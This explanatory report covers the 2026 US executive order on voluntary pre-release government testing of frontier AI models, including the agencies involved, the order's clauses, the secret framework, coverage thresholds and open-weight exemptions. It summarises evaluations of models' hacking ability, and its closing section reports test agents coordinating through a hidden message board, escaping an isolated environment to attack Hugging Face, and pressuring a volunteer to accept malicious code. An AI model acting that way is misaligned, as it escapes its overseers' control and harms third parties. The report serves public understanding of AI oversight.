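# How US government evaluations of advanced AI models work for the companies that take part

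## Who tests AI models for the US government, and why it began

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models to let federal experts test the models before release. Several agencies then wrote a voluntary framework to carry out the request. The White House said that the framework was complete by 1 August, but had not published the text by mid-October. No federal law requires companies to take part. A small office in the Commerce Department has tested unreleased models since 2024, under agreements with the companies that made them. The order gave the intelligence and security agencies the leading role and focused the new review on the models' ability to hack.

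### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Claude Mythos Preview was a frontier model when the San Francisco company Anthropic announced it in April 2026. A *developer* is the company that trains a model and decides on its release. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and OpenAI develops the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated company network and counted how many of the 32 steps of an attack it completed. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues,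 2026) describes one that Anthropic runs on roughly a thousand open-source software projects. The company grades the worst crash each model can cause in those projects, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

A *safeguard* is anything a developer adds to stop people from using a model to cause harm, such as a filter that detects a request for a working cyberattack and blocks the answer. Safeguards complicate testing because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. To measure that ability, evaluators need a version with the safeguards reduced or turned off.

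Mythos Preview is a *closed* model, which means customers can use it only through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider's, and Anthropic can cut off their access. Anyone can download the trained parameters of *open-weight* models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run them on their own computers. The developer cannot recall these models or stop others from removing their safeguards, even if a test finds a danger after release.

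### The agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done the testing since 2024. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, which writes technical standards and does not regulate anyone. CAISI tests closed models by agreement with their developers, but it can simply download open-weight models. The article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes CAISI's comparison of one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with other models on nine public benchmarks and a private one, PortBench, in which a model must port command-line tools from one programming language to another. NIST also grades models outside CAISI's agreements. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July on a scheme that scores these models in selected areas on exclusive data.

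The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's electronic spying and codebreaking service. Under the June order, its Director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability is above a classified threshold. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency had taken a key role in the programme, though the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

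The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals defend theirs. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cyber policy, and its head, Sean Cairncross, advises the NSA's Director on which models to cover.

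The Treasury is an unusual choice for this work. Under the order, it designs the framework with the NSA and CISA, and it leads a new clearinghouse through which government and industry are to find and patch software flaws. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a tech industry source could not see what the department's "substantive expertise in this area" was. Frazier and Rozenshtein guessed in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that the Treasury was given this role because its secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken an outsized part in AI policy that spring.

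The last agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce. It administers export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain technologies abroad. Trump's order does not mention the bureau, but this list includes it because, unlike CAISI, it can forbid companies from doing certain things.

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of "heated wrangling" in which Commerce tried to keep CAISI in the lead and the intelligence agencies tried to take over. The practical case against CAISI was that its experts, as Kahn notes, do not necessarily have access to classified information about threats, or the advanced hacking expertise that parts of the security establishment have. In the signed order, the NSA's Director decides and the Commerce Department is one of several bodies to consult,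 so the intelligence side largely won on hacking.

### From the 2023 commitments to CAISI

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts. That October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that required some developers to report to the government. NIST soon set up an AI Safety Institute, which signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

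Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". According to MeriTalk, CAISI later renegotiated the two agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June 2026 order as part of an apparent shift in emphasis from building human values into AI systems to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The administration otherwise presented itself as freeing the industry from government overreach. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists the "overreaching and harmful AI policies" of the Biden years among the things Trump had eliminated.

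That record made the administration an unlikely sponsor of pre-release testing, so the events of April 2026 need describing in some detail.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for defenders to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

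A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is working code that uses it. Earlier models were decent at finding vulnerabilities but bad at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway in another 29 cases. On the crash scale described above, Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten separate programs, all fully patched.

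The researchers used a simple method. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model in a paragraph or so to find a security vulnerability, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. They assigned each copy of the model a different file, and at the end asked a fresh copy whether the reported bug was real and interesting. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most concerned that the model could both turn vulnerabilities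 into the building blocks of an attack and chain those blocks into a whole one.

When Anthropic made these claims about its own product, over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders could check very few of them. (Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the hidden reports so that it could later prove it had not made them up.) The British results matter more because so little could be checked. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. On a simulated company network that the testers estimated would take a human 20 hours, it went from first reconnaissance to full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the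 institute declined to say whether it could break into a well-defended system. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in mid-May that a newer version had taken over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and had completed a second one that the first version could not finish.

Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do any of this, which was probably the most awkward fact for policymakers. Carlini and colleagues attributed the hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every frontier developer was pursuing. By late May, Kahn wrote, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos on OpenAI's own tests and on the British institute's. One company's decision to hold back a model could therefore delay the spread of these skills, but not for long.

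### The May draft and the June order

The first official response was improvised. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). When Anthropic wanted to give the model to about 70 more organisations, the White House objected on national security grounds. Kahn called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model, and pointed out that OpenAI did not get the same scrutiny when it widened access to GPT-5.5. On 5 May, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

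Meanwhile, officials were drafting an executive order and disagreed publicly about how far it should go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, which cannot be sold without approval. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, was much milder than Hassett's version. A developer could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations that would get it before the public. A separate clause said the order did not create any mandatory licensing. Some press accounts wrongly describe the access as mandatory. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*,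 otherwise the most detailed report of how the order was revived, says the earlier proposal "would have required" it.

Trump was due to sign on 21 May, with technology executives attending. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the guests were already flying in. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

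By most accounts, the decisive voice was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would amount to a licensing regime, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. He had also argued on his podcast that pre-release approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. That was a fair description of May 2026, but it would remain true only if every developer kept choosing to withhold such models.

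Others may also have swayed Trump, but this is less certain. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had joined Sacks in persuading the White House. Both camps denied it. According to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same of Zuckerberg. The sources for the claim are anonymous. The industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the voluntary system, while some companies pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

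The administration revived the order within two weeks. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* summarises Politico's reporting of three camps in the administration: Sacks, who wanted a free hand for industry; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos; and Wiles and Bessent, who wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look. WIRED's sources credit Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross with reviving the order. Executives at several of the largest AI firms helped by telling officials that models would only grow more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Trump approved a revised text on the evening of Monday 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

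The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found two notable differences: the window shrank from 90 days to 30, and the agencies now had to consult NIST through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war", since Trump had signed practically the same document. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, supports Cooksey's view and keeps the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement.

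Sacks and his allies had worried about what the system might become under a future president, but a developer with a model nearly ready in the summer of 2026 had more immediate things to consider. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, conceded that companies that take part release their models later than those that do not. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to work more closely on security with defence and civilian agencies, and to face more probing questions about how they had built and trained their models and the results of their own attempts to break them. Most of the practical terms were left to a framework that the public has not seen.

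## What the June 2026 order and its framework lay down

Section 3, the part of the order that deals with testing, runs to fewer than 400 words. The framework that agencies wrote under it is a seven-page document, and the public knows it only through court papers and press accounts from unnamed sources. Any arrangement for testing models, whether a law, a contract or an informal promise, has to settle the same eight questions:

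- Which models? A rule can count the computation that went into training, measure what a model can do, or simply name the companies.
- Which dangers? Hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control over a model call for different tests and different experts.
- Who tests? A spy agency has secret knowledge of real attacks, while a standards laboratory finds it easier to publish its methods.
- With what access? Evaluators may get the service that customers use, a version without safeguards, or the trained parameters themselves.
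- When? An early version may lack abilities that later training adds, but testing a finished one leaves little time for repairs.
- Under what confidentiality? An unreleased model is one of its developer's most valuable secrets, and a list of what it can break into would be useful to a criminal.
- Who sees the results? They might go to the developer, other agencies, Congress, allied governments or the public.
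- What follows from them? A bad result might lead to a ban, a delay, a repair or nothing.

Section 3 fully settles only two of these, the danger and the timing, and much of the press has misreported the timing.

### Section 3, clause by clause

According to the text on the White House website, this section of the order gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build the system: the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary), acting through the NSA's Director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's Director. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the President's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, who takes part through the Director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which can contribute only through NIST's place on the consultation list or under a catch-all phrase about other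 agencies. Developers cannot tell from this section whose staff will evaluate their models.

Clause (a) requires a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that fell below it would be outside the order even if it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen or resisted its developer's attempts to shut it down. The rules that Anthropic (2026) proposed in the same month are broader, covering four categories of risk that include offensive cyber operations, biological weapons and loss of control of AI systems.

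Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's commentary, contrasts the new benchmark with the government's earlier compute thresholds, which were based on the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, but it cannot check its model against a classified test. The firm also points out that the order does not describe how the benchmark will work. Clause (a) applies to "AI models" in general, without distinguishing closed models from open-weight ones or American models from foreign ones.

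The usual and sensible reading is that the NSA's Director both sets the threshold and decides whether a particular model meets it, but the wording is loose. Officials must "determine the threshold", and "such a determination" belongs to the Director, after consulting several colleagues. Read literally, that covers only setting the threshold and leaves no one to judge individual models. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could in principle complete the process without learning its results.

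Clause (b) directs the same officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" and lists what developers "would be able to" do under it. Under item (i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. Under item (ii), it can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

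On the order's wording alone, a developer could hand over a model under item (i) with no promise of confidentiality and no deadline for an answer. The protections and time limit in item (ii) apply only to covered models. But somebody presumably has to run the classified benchmark on a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold, so the government may need access before anyone knows whether the model is covered. The framework may well deal with this.

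The order sets the 30-day window before companies "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", rather than before public release. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get the model. Some news coverage gets this timing wrong. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as a request for previews before models reach the public, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* describes government access for up to 30 days before release. Some legal commentary, including Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, describes the timing correctly.

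If a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October, the government's access would begin on 1 September at the earliest, and the access window would close when those companies get the model. Section 3 sets no date for the public release, which could come at any time after that, or never.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through this kind of staged release in the weeks after the order, before the framework existed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI instead began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. On 8 July, news came that the administration had agreed to a broad launch. The twelve days between those dates would fall outside the 30-day window, so a company that planned its launch around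 "30 days before release" could badly underestimate the total delay.

Thirty days is also the maximum. The order sets no minimum and gives the government no way to extend the period if it finds something alarming on day 29. The date depends on the developer's own plan.

The order is much less clear about what the government may do with the model during that time. It never defines "access", and item (ii) does not mention testing. Officials could spend the month measuring the model's abilities, or they could use it to look for flaws in federal networks. The second use is plausible because Section 2 of the order treats covered models as defensive tools. It directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to them where appropriate.

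Under item (iii), the developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners. The stated aims are "secure innovation" and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The item sets no other criteria, no limit on the number of partners and no rule for resolving disagreements over a partner.

If the benchmark shows a model taking over a well-defended company network by itself, the only consequence under Section 3 is that the model becomes "covered". If the developer agrees, the government then gets early access to it, followed by defenders. No clause sets a pass mark, requires the developer to repair anything or allows the government to hold the model back, and clause (c) rules out reading the section as authority for a licence.

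The scheme therefore resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing more than a safety inspection. A high score identifies a model that defenders should have before attackers do. Giving defenders early access makes some sense for hacking, because the skill that helps attackers find flaws also helps software companies find and patch them. It would make much less sense for biological weapons, because there is no equivalent way to fix the human body's vulnerabilities. The order's focus on hacking and its lack of consequences are probably connected. Even for hacking, though, the order doesn't address what happens if a model finds flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would answer to an agency with the authority to act on their test results.

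A bad result could still have consequences under other laws. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of them to apply export controls to two Anthropic models. Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked during a review would need some other ground for a lawsuit, such as a signed agreement.

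### What court papers and the press reveal about the framework

The text was still secret in early November 2026. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the lawsuit the advocacy group filed on 1 September to obtain it. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages.

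The government did have to supply an index of those records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it. The index lists a seven-page Word document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. The messages identify the trusted partners "cleared" to receive a covered model before release. Officials drew the names from confidential customer lists that the cyber director's office had received, presumably from the developers.

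These descriptions are the best evidence of how item (iii) works in practice. They suggest that a company proposes customers and the government approves some or all of them. The earliest message was sent five weeks before the framework came out, so officials were approving partners before they had finished writing the rules.

Most of what the public knows about the document's contents comes from a White House meeting on 4 August, where officials went over it with companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on several people "briefed on meetings" at the White House, so some of them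 may have been repeating what others had heard.

According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The exclusion of open models is the best-supported part of this definition, because three people familiar with the policy separately confirmed it to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them.

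If the reports are accurate, this definition differs from the order's in more than its treatment of open models. Under the order, a model that crosses the threshold stays above it, but "state-of-the-art" is relative, so a model dangerous enough to be covered in August could drop out by December because three better ones had appeared. The reported definition may also be wider, since "national security risks" could include biological weapons as well as hacking. Whether it does is unclear to people outside the process, and perhaps to some inside it. Nolan's source, who was familiar with the briefing, said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks".

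Axios and Nolan both report that officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Testing a near-final version is more accurate because later training can add abilities that an early version lacks. But item (i) of the order is about models "under development", and companies want to know early whether a model is likely to be covered. Both needs may be met if a company can get a provisional answer on an early version and submit the finished model later, though no report describes such a procedure.

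The security terms are stricter than the order's general language might suggest. Axios reported that during the 30 days the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who was using them. Axios did not say whether the government or the developer would own those environments. This matters because a developer can cut off access to a model on its own computers, but has to trust a government facility if it sends the parameters there.

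Axios also wrote in the same report that "employees would be limited from accessing models," without specifying whose employees. Nolan thought this "seems to suggest" the developer's own staff. That would be a remarkable concession, because companies use their unreleased models internally and earlier governance proposals have often overlooked the practice. Internal use was a current concern in August because an unreleased OpenAI model had played a part in recent hacks by the company's own AI agents.

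The insider-risk rules in item (ii) could at least as easily be about federal employees and contractors, because the order's wording makes the rules conditions on the government's access. A developer giving that access would worry that these people might copy the model or talk about it. Until someone produces the text, the limit on developers' staff is best treated as a reporter's reasonable guess.

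Officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the review, and no single office is in charge of it, which is consistent with the long list of names in Section 3. Some agencies' roles also seem to have been undecided after the framework was supposedly complete. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported on 12 August that the White House was still settling what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. The framework and the benchmarking process were both due by 1 August, but the official who told Axios that the deadline had been met was referring only to the framework.

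The table below takes the eight questions in the same sequence as the list above.

| In the order | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Covers AI models above a threshold, with the NSA's Director making the determination | Only closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks, according to Axios; Dahlkamp and colleagues also report that open models are exempt | Where the threshold lies, and what "state-of-the-art" means |
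| Names "advanced cyber capabilities" as the only danger | "National security risks", according to Axios | Whether the framework extends to biological weapons or loss of control |
| Puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in the lead, with NIST among those they consult | Review by officials from several agencies, according to Axios | Whose staff run the tests, and whether CAISI takes part |
| Provides for government "access", without defining it | High-security storage and access logs, according to Axios; limits on employees, whom Nolan takes to be the developer's | Whether evaluators get the parameters or a version without safeguards |
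| Allows up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Near-final versions preferred, according to Axios and Nolan | How long a decision on coverage takes, and how long partners have the model before the public does |
| Calls for rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use | Review under "agreed-upon security terms", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) | What the terms are, and what a developer can do if officials break them |
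| Lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No details | Whether developers always get their results, and whether Congress or allied governments see them |
| Provides for joint selection of trusted partners, and no other consequence | Partners drawn from customer lists and cleared for access, according to Bot Mutiny | What happens after a bad result, and whether a foreign government can be a partner |

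## Which models are covered

Governments have used two kinds of rule to decide which AI models need special attention. A *compute threshold* is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, while a *capability threshold* is based on what the finished model can do. California's law on frontier models uses a compute threshold, and the June order uses a capability threshold.

### Counting training operations

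Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

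A model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the line at 10^26, so the law would apply to this model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, as De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out. Fairly ordinary design choices can move a model across either line:

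| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 10^11 | 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

The column lists parameters "used per token" because many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the estimate includes only the active ones. A model with a trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token belongs in the third row.

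Developers can calculate this total before training begins, but De Mooy calls compute a screen, not a definition of risk. A company can plan a training run to finish just under the threshold, better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a little extra training at the end can add skills. California's law partly addresses the last problem by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It does much less about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one that someone else paid to train.

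The link between a model's size and its danger seems to be weakening for hacking. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models. The California Legislature anticipated this and stated in its law that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

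### Measuring what a model can do

Two models that each took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train could easily differ in whether they meet a capability threshold. If much of a model's training was on writing and debugging code, it might be good at hacking, while a model trained mainly on translation and video might not be.

Whether a model is covered can depend on how officials word the threshold. Mythos Preview took over the British institute's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which would meet a threshold of "at least one full takeover" but not "a takeover in most attempts". The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and would meet both, though with only ten attempts each, luck could explain much of the difference.

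NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a benchmark able to detect when a model has become dangerous is a better basis for oversight than the one in Biden's 2023 order. That seems right about accuracy, at least for the one danger the June order addresses. But a benchmark is less predictable for developers, who can't know a model's score until they have paid to train it.

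De Mooy suggests a way to give companies some predictability while keeping the tests secret. For decades, export-control rules have included public thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer hardware performance, while the government has kept its own assessment methods classified. Officials could publish a rough screen for AI models, based on compute or categories of ability, and keep the actual tests secret. Companies would then know before a training run ended whether to expect a review. A detailed public list of hacking abilities might help adversaries, and would let developers aim just below the listed levels. Developers could also aim just below a compute threshold, but publishing one would hardly help adversaries, so it is difficult to see how it would harm national security.

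### How the NSA's Director decides

Under the June order, the NSA's Director decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark and threshold. Developers learn of the assessments only "as appropriate". In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) interpreted the order as letting the Director decide when to tell developers, although the text does not clearly assign that decision to anyone. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected the process to work as a classified intelligence function rather than a public rulemaking, which would have let companies comment on a draft threshold before it took effect.

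Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank the Abundance Institute, objected to this on the day of the signing. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). He is right about models already on the market, which the NSA can test as any other customer could. His claim is less clearly true of unreleased models, because in most cases a developer would have to supply the model before the agency could run a benchmark on it and officials could label it.

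Companies may never see the threshold for coverage, but a leading company can assume that its best model is above it. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the people who described the framework expected it to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not to Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. They also described the test as state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking, which is narrower than the "national security risks" in the Axios account and closer to the order.

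Companies just behind the leaders have a harder time telling whether their models are covered. If one of them finishes a model in December 2026 that is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April, the model would probably be above a fixed threshold but no longer state of the art. The company could run public hacking benchmarks and compare its scores with those of models that the government has already asked developers to hold back, such as GPT-5.6. CAISI's published comparisons would have helped, but the senator wrote in response to reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing them. The company would then have to ask the government directly, preferably early, because the order sets no deadline for a reply.

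The formal threshold may also matter less than it appears to. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that "we want access to all the models". On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain whether the Director had formally found any of them to be above the threshold. If officials are slowing down models without such a finding, a company that correctly concludes it is below the threshold still can't be sure that its model won't be slowed down.

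### Open-weight models

If an American company were about to release an open-weight model as good at hacking as a closed model that the NSA has designated, the order's wording would allow the Director to designate the open-weight model too. But the framework, as several news outlets have described it, would exempt that model.

This seems backwards as a safety measure, because open models are the ones a developer can't recall. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a defence of open models, accepts that the government could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release and share the findings with CAISI. It opposes a "regulatory cliff", where a developer whose open model crosses an arbitrary threshold faces liability and has no clear way to comply.

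The exemption probably has more to do with industrial policy. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference on 4 August that he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Officials went over the framework with companies the same day. Cairncross was on stage with the head of Reflection AI, an American company that builds open models. According to an account quoted in Lambert's *6 months to live for open models* (2026), a Reflection representative had lobbied for exemptions at a meeting in June. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, feared in July that the government would instead ban the most capable ones within six months.

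Exempt models might still face review later if their abilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news agency report that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. That would be more sensible than a permanent exemption, provided that the review happens before the next version is released. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a review can warn defenders but can't delay attackers.

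It is also unclear what counts as an open model before release. Outsiders can't download the model yet, so open and closed models differ only in what the developer plans to do. None of the reports explains how officials would treat a company that plans to sell access to a model in October and publish its weights in March. Nolan found that open-weight developers were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

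The framework is of very little use for Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot, for example, was not going to give the NSA its Kimi K3 model 30 days before release. "This was never going to be the right tool", Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios. The NSA could still download such a model after release and run its benchmark, so that defenders would at least know what attackers could now do with it.

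Whether to restrict the use of Chinese models is a separate dispute. According to Axios, the administration has considered putting their developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence, and officials have discussed an advisory against using the models. An earlier idea was to let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Lambert objects that a ban in the United States alone would not stop criminals, who could still get the models elsewhere. That is a good argument against a ban as a defence against hackers, but it doesn't apply to the hosting rule, which is meant to protect American customers from flaws in the models.

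### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their own models for months before anyone else gets them, and some models are never released. In the best-known example of what can go wrong, which began in early May 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model by running it as many *agents*, meaning copies that can use tools and take a series of actions without a person directing each one. According to two OpenAI researchers whose account Nolan relays, the agents struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The researchers said the notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partial exploits and handed out work.

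In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI had loosened the model's safeguards to measure how well it could find and exploit flaws, as Nextgov explains, and had believed the environment was isolated. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's invitation. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and some 700 had taken part in the attack.

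The framework did not exist yet when this happened. If it had, OpenAI could have asked whether the model was covered, but the timing of the 30-day window depends on when a developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, and a model with no planned release has no such date. OpenAI could have followed every step in the order and the NSA might still not have seen the model before July.

Earlier access wouldn't necessarily have made anyone safer, because the break-in happened during the sort of test that a government evaluator would want to run. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests. Nextgov reports that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and in the worst case tried to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, which the volunteer refused to do.

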